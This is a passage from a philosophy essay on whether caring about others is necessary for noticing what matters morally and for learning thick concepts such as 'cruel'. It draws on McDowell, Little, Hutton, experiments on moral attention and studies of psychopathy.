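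Sinhababu explains silencing in the same terms. A lecturer who has to supervise an exam doesn't weigh up the party she is missing, because she knows that she wouldn't abandon her students. She thinks of the party wistfully, as she would if it were on another continent. On this account, a consideration falls silent when someone knows that she won't act on it, so good reasons can fall silent as easily as bad ones. Sinhababu remembers eating sausages, fully aware that animals had suffered for them, without weighing the suffering against the taste. He thinks longtime smokers can be similarly resigned to the dangers of smoking. If he is right, we can infer from silencing what a person has settled on doing, but not how well she sees what matters.

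For Sinhababu, then, desire directs a person's attention to the injured man but doesn't change what they see when they look at him. A callous passer-by who happened to look could therefore have the same perception as a kind one and not be moved. McDowell thinks that what moves the kind person is part of how she sees the man. Both philosophers would expect kind people to notice more than callous people do, so evidence that they do can't settle the disagreement. Little's claim about reliability is compatible with either position. To decide between them, we would need to find a difference between kind and callous people that remains when they are looking at the same thing, and whether to expect one depends on what moral perception is.

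### Seeing that an act is wrong

Vance and Werner distinguish two ideas about moral perception that people often confuse. The first, which they call contentful moral perception, is that visual experience can represent moral properties as well as colours and shapes. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, illustrates it with a forester to whom a tree looks like a Scots pine. In the same way, an act might literally look cruel to someone with enough moral skill.

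According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin McBrayer defends moral perception against the objections that wrongness has no characteristic look and can't affect the eye. He replies that danger has no single look either, since a rattlesnake looks nothing like a loaded gun, yet we seem able to see that both are dangerous. He also argues that if two acts can't differ morally without differing in some ordinary way, then seeing an act's ordinary features may connect us closely enough with its moral ones for us to perceive them. These replies show at most that we might see wrongness. A critic can still say that we see the snake and very quickly judge it dangerous, and that we do the same with cruelty.

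Another objection is that people can form justified moral beliefs without seeing what those beliefs are about. Someone who reads a harrowing book about slavery can come to a justified belief that slavery is wrong, although she sees only print. Defenders can answer that the senses are only one source of moral beliefs, but then their model leaves out cases like that of Murdoch's M.

David Faraci argued in 2015 that even if we do have such experiences, moral knowledge can't begin with them. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, Norm sees that Vera is angry by seeing her scowl and furrowed brow. He can know this by looking only if he already knows that people who scowl like that are usually angry. Faraci thinks the same is true whenever we perceive one thing by perceiving another. So someone who watches a father hug his child can know by looking that this is good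 only if she already knows that parental affection is good.

It is hard to see how perception could have supplied that earlier knowledge. If she learned it by seeing that some previous hug was good, she needed background knowledge on that occasion too, and the same is true of every earlier occasion. She couldn't have learned it by watching many hugs and noticing that goodness went with them, because she would have had to recognise the goodness each time. And if she knew it without relying on experience, her moral knowledge didn't start with perception.

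Preston Werner replies that Faraci asks too much. We can recognize a chair even though hardly anyone could state a theory of what makes something a chair. Werner thinks it is enough if we have information below the level of belief that reliably takes us from seeing a seat and legs to seeing a chair. This is a good reply about chairs, where we soon discover our mistakes. But a woman who grew up among bigots may move just as smoothly from seeing two men hold hands to seeing something wrong. Werner can rightly say that her transitions are unreliable, but we need moral knowledge from somewhere else to find that out.

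Neither Faraci nor Werner treats concern as essential here. On Faraci's view, the onlooker needs good eyesight and the knowledge that parental affection is good, and an indifferent person can have both. On Werner's, she needs the right training. Werner does appeal to feeling, however, when he argues that contentful moral perception occurs. He imagines two people watching the father and child, one of whom is touched while the other, whose emotional empathy doesn't function normally, is unmoved. Werner suggests that the best explanation of this difference is that only the first person's experience represents the goodness of the hug.

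Alternatively, the two people may differ only in what they feel. Hutton points out that Werner's argument doesn't rule this out even by Werner's own standards. Pekka Väyrynen offers another explanation, based on quick, habitual inference. He describes a wine maker who calls a wine fine because of other qualities he tastes in it, and a connoisseur who says he can taste the fineness itself. They may be tasting exactly the same things, with the connoisseur drawing the conclusion too fast to notice. Even if Werner is right that the unmoved onlooker lacks a certain experience, the onlooker could still know that the hug was good, in the way the wine maker knows that the wine is fine.

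It is also unclear why an experience that represents goodness should move anyone. Werner (2023), in *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?*, considers whether this would be easier to explain if experience put us in direct contact with moral properties instead of merely representing them. He examines three arguments for direct contact and concludes that one gives it no support and the other two depend on controversial assumptions about the nature of ethics.

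### Moral words at the edge of visibility

Vance and Werner favour a more modest idea, attentional moral perception. On this view, people's attention tends to go to morally relevant features, such as a wince, and shifting their attention can change what they judge and decide. The view doesn't require anyone to see wrongness itself, so it doesn't depend on whether wrongness looks a particular way.

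Some of the evidence comes from experiments on reading. In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) flashed strings of letters on a screen and asked people whether each was a word. People recognised moral words, such as "kill" and "should", more often than non-moral words, such as "die" and "could", even though the experimenters had matched the two sets for length and frequency.

*Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016) reports the effect again and describes the test in detail. In the first experiment, 79 students judged 82 real words and 81 nonsense strings. Each item appeared for 40 milliseconds before a row of ampersands replaced it to stop the students from processing it further. The students recognised 63% of the moral words and 58% of the others. Guessing would have given about 50%, so they could barely see most of the words. The gap of five percentage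 points is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, argue that the effect comes from memory and has little to do with morality. Reading a word makes related words easier to recognise for a while, so someone who had just read "crime" would recognise "punishment" more easily. The moral words were more closely related to one another than the other words were. Firestone and Scholl also obtained the moral effect, but they found a similar advantage for words related to fashion and to transport, which presumably doesn't reflect a special sensitivity to those subjects.

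This is a serious criticism, but similar results can have different causes, and another part of the 2016 experiment is harder for it to explain. Before the reading test, the students spent a minute looking at a poster of eleven wanted murderers. One version had "arrested" written across eight of the faces, and the other across only two. Students who saw the poster with eight arrests later recognised fewer moral words. Gantman and Van Bavel conclude that people pick out moral words partly because they want justice, and do so less when something has satisfied that want. Both groups read the same list, so relations among its words can't explain the difference. If reading about law enforcement simply made similar words easier to recognise, students who saw more arrests should have recognised more moral words.

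Memory may still be involved, because murderers who remain free may keep people thinking about crime. The experimenters also analysed the results of the first 39 students before deciding to test another 40, which makes chance findings more likely. But they got the same result in a second experiment, with a story about an attacker who was arrested in one version and escaped punishment in the other.

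The result fits Sinhababu's view rather well, since hungry people also detect food words more readily. It is awkward for anyone who hopes that moral motives will give people a steady view of what matters, because such a motive can weaken after the police have caught eight murderers, while the woman on the train is still just as uncomfortable. These experiments also measure how easily people read the word "victim", which is very different from noticing a victim.

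### Where people look

Other studies more closely resemble Joan's situation. In one that Vance and Werner describe, people looked at a different picture with each eye, which makes them see the two pictures in alternation. They saw a face for longer if they had earlier read that the person had done something bad, such as throwing a chair at a classmate. In *Automatic detection of moral information*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity while people saw moral and immoral stimuli. Only the immoral stimuli produced an early automatic response, which was equally strong whether or not those stimuli were relevant to the participants' task.

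Attention of this sort needn't come from concern. Anyone has reason to watch a man who throws chairs, and a pickpocket has a special reason to recognise violent people. Studies of who looks at people in need would be more informative. Vance and Werner report that when people merely observe a wrong, they tend to look more at the victim than at the wrongdoer. They also describe research by Garon and colleagues, who showed people pictures of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to return a lost wallet, and asked them to justify their choices. The more often participants looked at the faces, the higher their justifications scored, whether or not they were autistic. But people who already reason well about such cases may simply know that faces are worth looking at.

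An experiment by Teoh and colleagues gives better evidence that where people look can affect what they do, independently of what they wanted to begin with. Participants accepted or rejected proposals for dividing money with an anonymous partner, knowing that each would get $50 if they refused. When they had only 1.5 seconds to decide, their generosity depended heavily on whether they looked first at their own payoff or their partner's. When they had ten seconds, the first look had no effect. In some trials the experimenters made them uncover a randomly chosen figure first, and this still influenced how generous they were.

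The attentional model doesn't require concern. Vance and Werner treat attunement to what matters as part of being virtuous, which leaves open that people who aren't virtuous may have it too. Young people with psychopathic traits look less at other people's eyes, but this doesn't show that they couldn't learn to look. Concern may matter more for how people respond to what they notice. Having to look at their partners' payoffs first presumably made participants more generous because they cared at least a little about their partners. Someone wholly indifferent would have given the partner's payoff no weight, even if he saw it first.

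### Tolstoy at the guillotine

Hutton accepts that attention helps people judge well, but argues that it can't give them moral knowledge by itself. Attention can show Joan that the woman is uncomfortable, but Joan needs a moral belief or some further awareness to conclude that anyone ought to do something about it. Often the relevant facts aren't visible. To recognise a politician's remark as a coded appeal to racists, for example, a listener may have to know how people have used the phrase before.

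Hutton's main example comes from Leo Tolstoy's *A Confession*. As a young man, Tolstoy believed in an ethics of progress that could justify capital punishment. Then he watched an execution in Paris. When he saw the head leave the body and heard it thump into the box, he understood "not just with my intellect but with my whole being" that no theory of progress could justify it. He already knew that guillotines cut off heads, and Hutton argues that if he had merely paid closer attention to such facts, he would have gone on applying his theory to them. An emotion such as horror can explain why he gave up the theory, because emotions can conflict with what a person already believes about right and wrong.

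Hutton therefore suggests that a virtuous person's sensitivity is a tendency to feel emotions that fit the situation. Emotions respond to memory, imagination and background knowledge as well as to the senses, so they can also account for the coded remark and the book about slavery. He thinks they explain attention too, because an emotion holds our attention on its object while we take in more about it. A woman who starts to get angry at an insult may calm down when she notices a wry smile and realises the speaker meant it kindly. But the remark had to register with her before she could become angry. Hutton allows for this by supposing that we monitor our surroundings for important things before we attend to them. Some detection must then come before emotion, and he doesn't show that a person without the emotion would be incapable of that detection.

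Tolstoy's change of mind is also a less clear case of moral insight than it seems. He may have been reacting to the blood, and if watching a surgeon amputate a leg would have horrified him as much, his horror was a poor guide to the wrongness of executions. Witnessing a murder can change people's minds in the other direction, convincing them that no punishment is too cruel. Hutton replies that even somewhat unreliable emotions can lead to knowledge if a person watches for signs that they are misplaced and discounts them when she finds any. This is sensible, but a person who does it is relying on more than her emotions.

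This model comes closest to making concern necessary, because people who care about nobody have little occasion for pity or guilt. But it doesn't require virtue, and it may not require a standing concern, since Tolstoy needn't have thought about the condemned man before that day. Hutton's other example is Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about the idea of turning in his friend Jim, a man escaping from slavery, even though he sincerely believes he should turn him in. Huck isn't a model of virtue, but his friendship makes him responsive to something that his principles keep him from seeing.

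John, the inattentive passenger, has sound principles by contrast. If someone made him notice the woman with the bags, he could work out, without feeling anything for her, that he should offer her his seat. Hutton agrees that attention helps people apply the moral beliefs they already have. If he is right about conversions, people who lack the relevant emotions will struggle most when their existing moral beliefs are mistaken.

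### Whom caring overlooks

Huck cares about Jim but never condemns slavery. Caring about particular people can leave us less attentive to everyone else. Rahal and colleagues, whose work Vance and Werner also report, divided participants into two groups and tracked their eye movements while they decided how to share money. Participants were more generous to members of their own group, and looked at more of the information before making decisions that affected those members. Both altruistic and selfish participants paid less attention to the other group, although the difference was smaller among the altruistic ones.

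The altruists offer some support to a defender of caring. Perhaps the father who is devoted to his own children and unfair to everyone else's goes wrong by caring too little about the others, and should widen his concern. But attention is limited in a way that goodwill is not. At a crowded swimming pool, he can wish every child well, but the more closely he watches his daughter, the less he will see of the other children.

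Sinhababu's example of the man behind the window points to another bias. The man is in as much pain as he would be if we could hear him moaning. But if vividness strengthens the effects of kindness, a kind person will attend more to suffering she can see and hear than to equal suffering elsewhere, even if she has no favourites. Becoming kinder won't remove this bias, because vividness most affects people who care. A callous official working from a table of figures might spread his attention more evenly than she does.

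Caring can also make people see things that aren't there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example of Susanna Siegel's in which Jill fears that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, her fear makes his face look angry, and she takes this as confirmation. Many experiments that seemed to show beliefs and wishes altering perception have turned out to have other explanations or be hard to replicate, so perhaps Jill sees Jack's face correctly and misreads it. Either way, she is wrong about him because his opinion matters to her. An anxious mother may hear illness in every cough. She will miss fewer emergencies than an indifferent babysitter but raise more false alarms. We can't call her the better perceiver without deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

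Other distortions come from how a society is organised. The Encyclopedia describes a person who believes that anyone in a hoodie is carrying a knife, and who therefore sees a knife when someone in a hoodie takes out a phone. Well-meaning people can pick up beliefs like this from which crimes newspapers report. A passenger who cares about everyone's safety may spend the journey watching a teenager in a hood and never notice the woman with the bags. Differences in power also affect who learns to notice whom. A maid whose job depends on her employer's mood becomes expert at reading his face, while he can get by without learning to read hers, even if he is fond of her. Hutton accepts that emotional training can go wrong in the same way, as when people grow up to feel moral hostility towards those with unusual but harmless sexual preferences.

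Someone who knows that she means well may be slow to suspect any of this. In Murdoch's story, M began to see D differently only after she recognized that she might be snobbish and jealous. The change involved both loving attention and distrust of her own first impression.

### Could something else hold attention?

Little says that caring is only contingently necessary for reliable awareness, so something else, such as money, might take its place. Vance and Werner describe an experiment by Hochman and colleagues in which people had to say which side of a screen had more dots. When accurate answers paid more, participants looked carefully at the gaps where dots were missing. When choosing one side paid more whether or not it was correct, they looked at the gaps less, and they looked least carefully when they answered wrongly.

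This gives McDowell some of the independent evidence he needed about Ruth, because it shows that wanting something can make a person see the relevant facts less accurately, though here the facts were about dots, not reasons. It also shows that money is a weak substitute for caring, because pay keeps attention on what matters only while it rewards getting things right. If a care home pays its staff for each completed form, they will look closely at the forms, but not necessarily at the residents.

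A checklist, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone wanting to look. A hospital could require its nurses to ask every patient, before any procedure, whether something is worrying them. The burned-out nurse would then learn of fears she might have missed, and so would a kind nurse who was tired or found a particular patient unpleasant. The experiment with the forced first look suggests that such prompts help most when people are in a hurry, as nurses often are. Because a checklist applies equally to patients nobody likes, it may well be more reliable than concern at revealing recurring needs that someone has anticipated.

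But a checklist covers only what its writers foresaw. A frightened patient may say that nothing is worrying him and then laugh too loudly at the nurse's joke. If McDowell is right about uncodifiability, no list could include every such sign. That doesn't make concern irreplaceable, because people can learn to recognise things that nobody has managed to list, as Nagase's radiologist does. The philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks that training can make our senses reliable detectors of morally relevant things, such as the whimper of a kicked dog. We could imagine training an indifferent nurse this way, by showing her thousands of patients and telling her afterwards which had been afraid. The patients could supply the answers, so the training wouldn't require a caring teacher.

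After her training, the nurse would still need a reason to keep looking, especially for kinds of distress that the training had left out. Pride in her work might be enough, and so might curiosity. Like concern, curiosity does not require knowing in advance what to look for. A novelist on the train may study the other passengers more closely than Joan does. She would probably notice the woman's discomfort, and might describe it better than Joan could. But she looks for what is interesting, and may stop paying attention to someone whose trouble is serious but dull. Joan's concern gives her a reason to keep looking at that person, though on a bad day she may be too tired to act on it.

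## Whether someone without the concern can learn to apply moral concepts

The indifferent nurse could learn to recognise fear because her patients could tell her afterwards whether she was right. We can't check a judgment of cruelty in that way, because the victim may not know that anything cruel has happened and the culprit may sincerely deny it. To teach someone who cares about nobody to recognise cruelty, we would have to show him examples that other people had already judged cruel or not, and hope that he could apply the concept to new cases. McDowell gives a reason to doubt that he could.

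### Words that describe and judge

"Cruel", "treacherous", "rude" and "honest" are thick concepts, which seem both to describe and to evaluate. If we call a remark cruel, we say roughly what it was like and also condemn it. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate a thing but barely describe it. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote that thick concepts "seem to express a union of fact and value".

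Non-cognitivists think this appearance is misleading. They hold that moral statements mainly express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than beliefs about how things are. Hare accordingly split thick concepts into a descriptive component and an evaluative one. On his analysis, "that was cruel", said of a remark, means that the remark had certain ordinary qualities and that the speaker disapproves of it because of them. McDowell calls this separation disentangling. If it is always possible, someone without the disapproval could learn the descriptive component by itself and use it to pick out cruel acts.

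Some words seem easy to learn to apply without sharing the concern behind them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard invented a tribe, the Kumi, who call an act "gopa" when they know it to be the killing of an outsider in the face of danger, and glory in it. Croom uses the example in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* to show how non-cognitivists think thick concepts work. An anthropologist who found the glorying repulsive could still learn to spot gopa acts. If "cruel" works like "gopa", an uncaring observer should have no trouble learning to apply it.

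### The outsider

McDowell argues in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that not every thick concept can work like this. He imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who wants to know which actions its members will apply the word to. McDowell allows that the outsider need not share their admiration for those actions. But if disentangling is always possible, the outsider should be able to predict new applications "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration", which McDowell finds implausible.

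His reason is that the actions may share nothing that an outsider could pick out. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes examples that Little gave in 2000. It might be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt or to leave someone off a party's guest list, but a doctor who inflicts pain during a spinal tap is not cruel. Little thinks we can't say what the first three share, or why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. Philosophers call a concept shapeless if the things it applies to share no pattern we could describe in non-evaluative terms.

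McDowell says there may be no neutral way of grouping just the cruel acts together, however many of them we list in neutral terms. This shapelessness doesn't make moral words arbitrary. McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so an exact copy of a cruel act would be cruel too. But this doesn't help the outsider, who will never meet an exact copy.

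The word "may" matters here because, as Väyrynen points out, McDowell is only trying to remove a prejudice against shapelessness. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. Croom tries to support it with the example of courage. Suppose we describe courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace would then count as courageous. We could exclude him by requiring that the aim not be foolish or contemptible, but then we would be using evaluative terms again. Croom is right about that repair, but we could more simply require that the person be in danger. The man isn't, and an outsider could notice this without evaluating anything. The failure of one crude description doesn't show that every description will fail. McDowell relies on his readers to agree that every description will,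 as he does with uncodifiability.

Väyrynen also argues that even if McDowell is right that an outsider couldn't go on to apply "cruel" to new cases, the reason may have nothing to do with evaluation. We can't group painful experiences together without the concept of pain, although "painful" isn't an evaluative term. Biologists classify anatomical structures in ways that needn't match any classification of genes, since a structure can develop normally even when a gene involved in it is disabled. So the outsider might simply lack the concept of cruelty, as a beginner in anatomy lacks anatomical concepts. McDowell could welcome the comparison, because he thinks that even adding 2 depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. But then he needs a further reason to think that the outsider's problem is a lack of concern.

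### Seeing torture as evil

In *Seeing and Caring*, Little argues that caring helps people notice what matters. She also argues that nobody can have an "autonomous understanding of moral concepts" without various emotions and motives.

Beck (2023), in *Attending to the Full Moral Landscape*, reports Little's example of two people who consider torture. One sees it as painful and the other as evil. According to Little, they differ because the second person acknowledges the pain as a reason not to torture. Little also describes a detached observer who knows all the physical, psychological and social facts, and for whom "all is seen but nothing is cared for". She thinks this observer's moral knowledge would be incomplete.

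The example shows that knowing about the pain isn't enough, since a sadist knows about it too. But Beck notes that Little takes motivational internalism for granted, and the example depends on it. Foot's amoral man can believe that the pain makes torture evil and gives decent people a reason to refrain, yet be unmoved himself. Little would say that he doesn't really acknowledge the reason, but that follows only if we already accept that acknowledging a reason involves being moved by it.

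Little's word "autonomous" makes her claim more modest than it first sounds. A man with no sense of smell can know that the milk is off because his wife tells him. When she is away, he can read the date on the carton, and he will usually be right. But the date is useful only because people who can smell and taste milk found out how long it keeps, and if one carton turns early, he won't notice. In the same way, someone without the relevant emotions could learn from others that torture is evil and which signs usually go with evil. If Little is right, though, he couldn't check those signs or the judgments behind them for himself. She can therefore accept that he would often give correct answers. A counterexample would be someone who lacked the emotions and could still tell when his teachers were wrong.

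### Must there be a pattern to learn?

Hare thought McDowell's outsider could apply moral concepts perfectly well. He imagined a hard-bitten person who can recognise the qualities that people call kind, but doesn't value them. If this person meets someone whose qualities are slightly different, he can predict that those who value the old qualities will value the new ones too, and call their possessor kind. Blomberg objects that Hare has assumed what he needs to prove, namely that kind people share some descriptive quality from which the hard-bitten person can extrapolate. Blomberg also thinks the burden of proof is on Hare, who has to say that we can disentangle every thick concept, while McDowell needs only one important exception. That is fair in a dispute about whether non-cognitivism is true. It matters less to the question of how many moral concepts an uncaring person could learn to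 apply, because such a person might fail with one and master all the others.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give a general reason to expect a pattern. They stress how much our moral judgments depend on descriptive information. For example, we hear that someone broke a promise and judge the action wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again.

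Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument that the things a word applies to share a pattern. People have finite lives, so they can't learn a word by meeting everything it applies to. Yet after enough examples they can apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the cases have something in common and that people have grasped it. The common element may be very complicated, and it may be a list of alternatives. For instance, perhaps no single feature belongs to all games, but every game has at least one feature from a certain list. If cruel acts had no such pattern, they argue, it would be incredible that people apply "cruel" so consistently to those acts and no others.

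Tsu replies that nobody has produced the pattern even for "game", and that if it is enormously complicated, we need an account of how anyone learns it. People may instead learn from typical examples. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird more quickly than they do a penguin, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones. They may also learn generalisations that allow exceptions, such as that birds fly. These are good replies to the claim that all the instances must share something. But an uncaring observer could presumably learn typical examples and rough generalisations too, so these replies do little to support McDowell's doubts about the outsider.

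Tsu's other reply, which he bases on McDowell, is more useful here: people's responses may be what unites the cases. Children learn the word "funny" from a limited number of jokes, perhaps by learning to use it for what amuses them rather than by detecting a pattern in the jokes. They may mostly agree because similar things amuse them. A child whom nothing amused could hear the same jokes and have no idea which others to call funny. If people likewise learn to call an act cruel when it appals them in a certain way, their learning from finitely many examples doesn't show that someone who wasn't appalled could learn the word from those examples.

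Someone without the concern could instead study what appals people, much as a humourless theatre manager can learn which comedians to book by watching audiences. Human reactions are as much a part of nature as anything else. Chappell's *Moral Perception* (2008) also gives some reason to think he could succeed. A square grid of sixteen dots contains a cross and four smaller squares, whether or not anyone notices them, and creatures with different interests might notice different patterns. Similarly, Joan's concern may make the pattern in cruel acts obvious to her, but people without that concern may still be able to find it.

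Simon Blackburn shows that a non-cognitivist can do without a pattern. He agrees with Hare that describing something is different from having an attitude to it. But he doesn't think the description has to determine where the word applies, because people can have the same attitude to very different things. He asks only that they worry when they react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between them. According to Blomberg, Blackburn accepts that "funny" is shapeless, but thinks "cruel" and "courageous" do have a descriptive shape. For instance, people usually call someone courageous for overcoming dangers that would daunt others. Blackburn thinks such concepts also have the advantage that they should be easier to teach. So an uncaring person would probably learn "cruel" more easily than a humourless person would learn "funny", at least for the sort of cruelty that nobody disputes.

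### Understanding an outlook without sharing it

Williams agrees with McDowell that neutral descriptions alone don't enable an outsider to anticipate how people will use a thick concept. But he says that an insightful observer can learn to anticipate this without sharing their values, if he grasps the concept's evaluative point in imagination. An atheist historian may know what a seventeenth-century Puritan would have called blasphemous, even in a case no Puritan ever met, because she understands what Puritans revered.

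An example from Tsu shows what grasping the point of a concept can add. People in China would see filial piety in an elderly man who dressed in colourful costumes and danced before his aged parents. A foreigner might watch several such dances and notice what they had in common without knowing why they showed filial piety. Once someone explains that the man is acting like a child so that his parents can forget how old they are, the foreigner may recognise filial piety in a middle-aged woman who asks her father to teach her a card game she already knows. He can do this even though the two acts look nothing alike, and without thinking that children owe their parents any such thing.

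Blomberg complains that nobody has explained how grasping an evaluative point in imagination differs from accepting the evaluation. The historian's case suggests an answer, which is that a person can reason within an outlook without being guided by it. She can work out which facts a Puritan would consider relevant and what the Puritan would conclude from them, but she doesn't feel guilty when she breaks the Sabbath.

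McDowell makes a similar allowance in *Virtue and Reason*. He says that to understand a virtuous person's actions, we have to "share, or at least comprehend" her perception of what is salient, and that we have to do this essentially from within. He explains in note 33 that he writes "essentially" because a person can appreciate how things look to others without thinking as they do, if there is "a sufficient affinity" between their outlook and his own.

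This concession greatly limits what the outsider argument can prove. The argument still gives reason to doubt that someone could learn to apply moral concepts by trying to predict moral talk without asking what it is for. But it doesn't show that someone who lacks the virtuous person's concern couldn't learn to apply them if he has a similar enough concern of his own.

McDowell doesn't say how close someone must come to sharing a moral concern to learn the concepts that depend on it. A father who loves only his own children can probably understand what a stranger's child means to her parents. A burned-out nurse can draw on what she used to care about. A complete egoist has less to go on, but he knows what it is to be humiliated and to want it to stop. That might be enough for him to understand "cruel", though perhaps not "loyal", if he has never put anyone else first. Someone who had never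 wanted or minded anything would have no such experience to draw on, and it is much harder to see how he could grasp the point of either word.

### A hundred labelled cases

Suppose Tomas is clever and good at working out what other people think and feel. He hates being hurt or laughed at, but he doesn't care how anyone else is faring. His teachers give him a hundred short descriptions of things people have done, half labelled "cruel" (such as kicking a dog) and half labelled "not cruel" (such as giving someone a spinal tap). In every case labelled "cruel", somebody ends up in pain or upset.

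Then they give him a new kind of case. A widow with dementia asks every evening when her husband will be home. A care worker says six o'clock, so that he and a colleague can laugh as they watch her put on her best coat and wait by the door. She enjoys getting ready, and by bedtime she has forgotten it. In a second case, another worker gives her the same answer because the truth would make her grieve again. The teachers judge that the first worker was cruel and the second was not, but they don't tell Tomas.

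He could generalize from the hundred labels in more than one way. He may have concluded that an act is cruel if it makes someone suffer for no good reason, or that it is cruel if it toys with someone's feelings or disregards them. Suppose that both ideas fit every case he has seen. The first implies that neither worker was cruel, because the widow doesn't suffer, so only the second gives the teachers' answer.

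Hare would expect Tomas to get both cases right if they are similar enough to the earlier ones, since he only has to predict what people who hate cruelty will say. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect a pattern that covers both the dog and the widow, and their argument doesn't imply that Tomas's indifference must keep him from seeing it. But the pattern may be so complicated that a hundred cases are too few for him to learn it, so they could explain a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Blackburn's view suggests that Tomas will do well with ordinary cruelty but be less reliable where people's reactions go beyond any description they share, as they may in the widow's case.

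McDowell's prediction would depend on how Tomas approaches the task. If Tomas merely looks for features that go with the label, McDowell sees no reason to think he could apply it correctly to new cases. But Tomas might ask why anyone objects to the acts labelled "cruel". He would hate people to make a fool of him, even if he never found out, and he may realise that the first worker does this to the widow. Note 33 allows that he could succeed this way, and Williams would expect an insightful observer to do so. Little could also accept that Tomas will answer correctly, but she would expect him to keep depending on his teachers' judgments.

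A single correct answer would show very little, since Tomas could have guessed it. Pairs of cases like the two care workers are more informative, because both workers say the same thing to the same woman and a crude rule will often treat them alike. If Tomas judged dozens of such pairs correctly, in settings unlike any he had seen, it would be unreasonable to deny that someone without concern for others can learn where "cruel" applies.

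Even this wouldn't refute McDowell. The more varied the cases Tomas gets right, the more likely it seems that he has grasped the point of the word, which McDowell allows. To refute the outsider argument, we would have to know that Tomas succeeded by matching features alone, and we can't learn that from his answers. Asking him to explain them would help. If he says that the first worker made a toy of a woman who trusted him, he has probably seen the point, though he might have learned to talk this way from his teachers.

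Correct answers also wouldn't show that Tomas sees the trick as a caring person sees it. Chappell describes a colour scientist who calculates from data about light that something is green, and so knows that it is green without seeing that it is. Tomas might know in the same way that the trick was cruel, without its cruelty ever striking him as a reason to stop the worker.

We could test Little's claim about autonomy by letting the teachers make a mistake. Väyrynen points out that people who use a word competently can still be wrong about what it applies to. Suppose the teachers grew up watching dogs attack a chained bear for sport, and they label this "not cruel" but label a man beating his dog for fun "cruel". Tomas can't find any difference that would justify this. By Blackburn's standard of consistency he should be worried, but he could meet that standard by calling both acts cruel or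 neither. If he changes as few labels as possible, his answer will depend on how many of the hundred cases involve bears. Someone who cared about animals would have little doubt about which label to change.

This makes Little's claim more plausible, but caring may not be the only way to decide. A lawyer who thinks a tax is unjust can still see that a court has misunderstood what the tax is for. If Tomas understands that people condemn cruelty because of what it does to the victim, he can see that the bear is a victim too. He might see this before his teachers do, because he has no fond memories of the sport and doesn't mind offending people who enjoy it.

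Tomas would find it harder if people disagreed about the point of the word. Some would say that a man who mocks his dead mother is being cruel to her, and others that nobody can be cruel to the dead. Tomas could explain what follows from each view, but he might have no basis for preferring one to the other. Little believes that an autonomous understanding of cruelty requires more than this, and that may be right. But people who care a great deal about one another also disagree about such cases, so caring doesn't settle them either.

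## Evidence from people with reduced concern for others

Tomas is invented, but some real people care unusually little about how others are faring, and psychologists have asked them to judge moral cases. Most of these people have psychopathy, a set of personality traits that includes shallow feelings, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. They should give many correct answers if Tomas could learn where "cruel" applies. But if nobody can see what matters without concern, they should make some mistakes, from which we should be able to learn what concern contributes.

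A study might test whether people give the right verdict, whether they notice what matters without prompting, or whether they understand why it matters. John, the inattentive passenger, would give the right verdict in a questionnaire about women standing with heavy bags. A prisoner who has learned only that hitting people leads to trouble would also give the right verdict about hitting. Most studies of psychopathy ask for verdicts, and some ask for reasons. These studies provide little evidence about noticing, because a written description usually has to mention whatever makes the case moral. In one standard story, a child pulls another child's hair and the victim cries. Because the story mentions the crying, readers don't have to notice it for themselves.

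The studies also compare people who care less with people who care more, since almost everyone cares about someone. Clinicians usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, scoring twenty items from 0 to 2 after an interview and a review of the person's records. An adult who scores 30 or more generally counts as psychopathic (Quigley 2015, *Caring and the Apprehension of Value*). But callousness is only one of the twenty items, and others concern traits such as impulsiveness or a criminal past, so a man could score 30 and still be devoted to his sister.

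### Pulling hair and talking in class

The best-known evidence comes from a task that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children in the 1970s. In the task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes it, children hear about a moral transgression, such as hitting someone, or a conventional one, such as chewing gum in class. They say whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at another school, and why. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said, because it hurts, but that chewing gum would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

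In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic prisoners and ten other prisoners. His moral stories included the one about hair-pulling, and his conventional ones included a boy who wears a skirt and two children who talk in class. According to Quigley, the psychopathic prisoners cited rules far more often than anyone's welfare to justify their answers. They also failed to distinguish the two kinds of transgression when Blair asked what would happen if someone in authority allowed the act.

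Blair's psychopathic prisoners justified their answers by talking about rules instead of victims, which seems to suggest that they knew hitting was forbidden but not what else was wrong with it. But someone who knew only that hitting was forbidden should say it would be fine if the teacher allowed it. The prisoners made the opposite mistake and said that even talking in class would be wrong with the teacher's permission. Blair thought they wanted to seem reformed to improve their chances of release. He may well be right, but they might have talked about rules instead of victims for the same reason, which makes that result hard to interpret too. Later researchers have also had trouble reproducing the difference Blair found in how people justify their answers.

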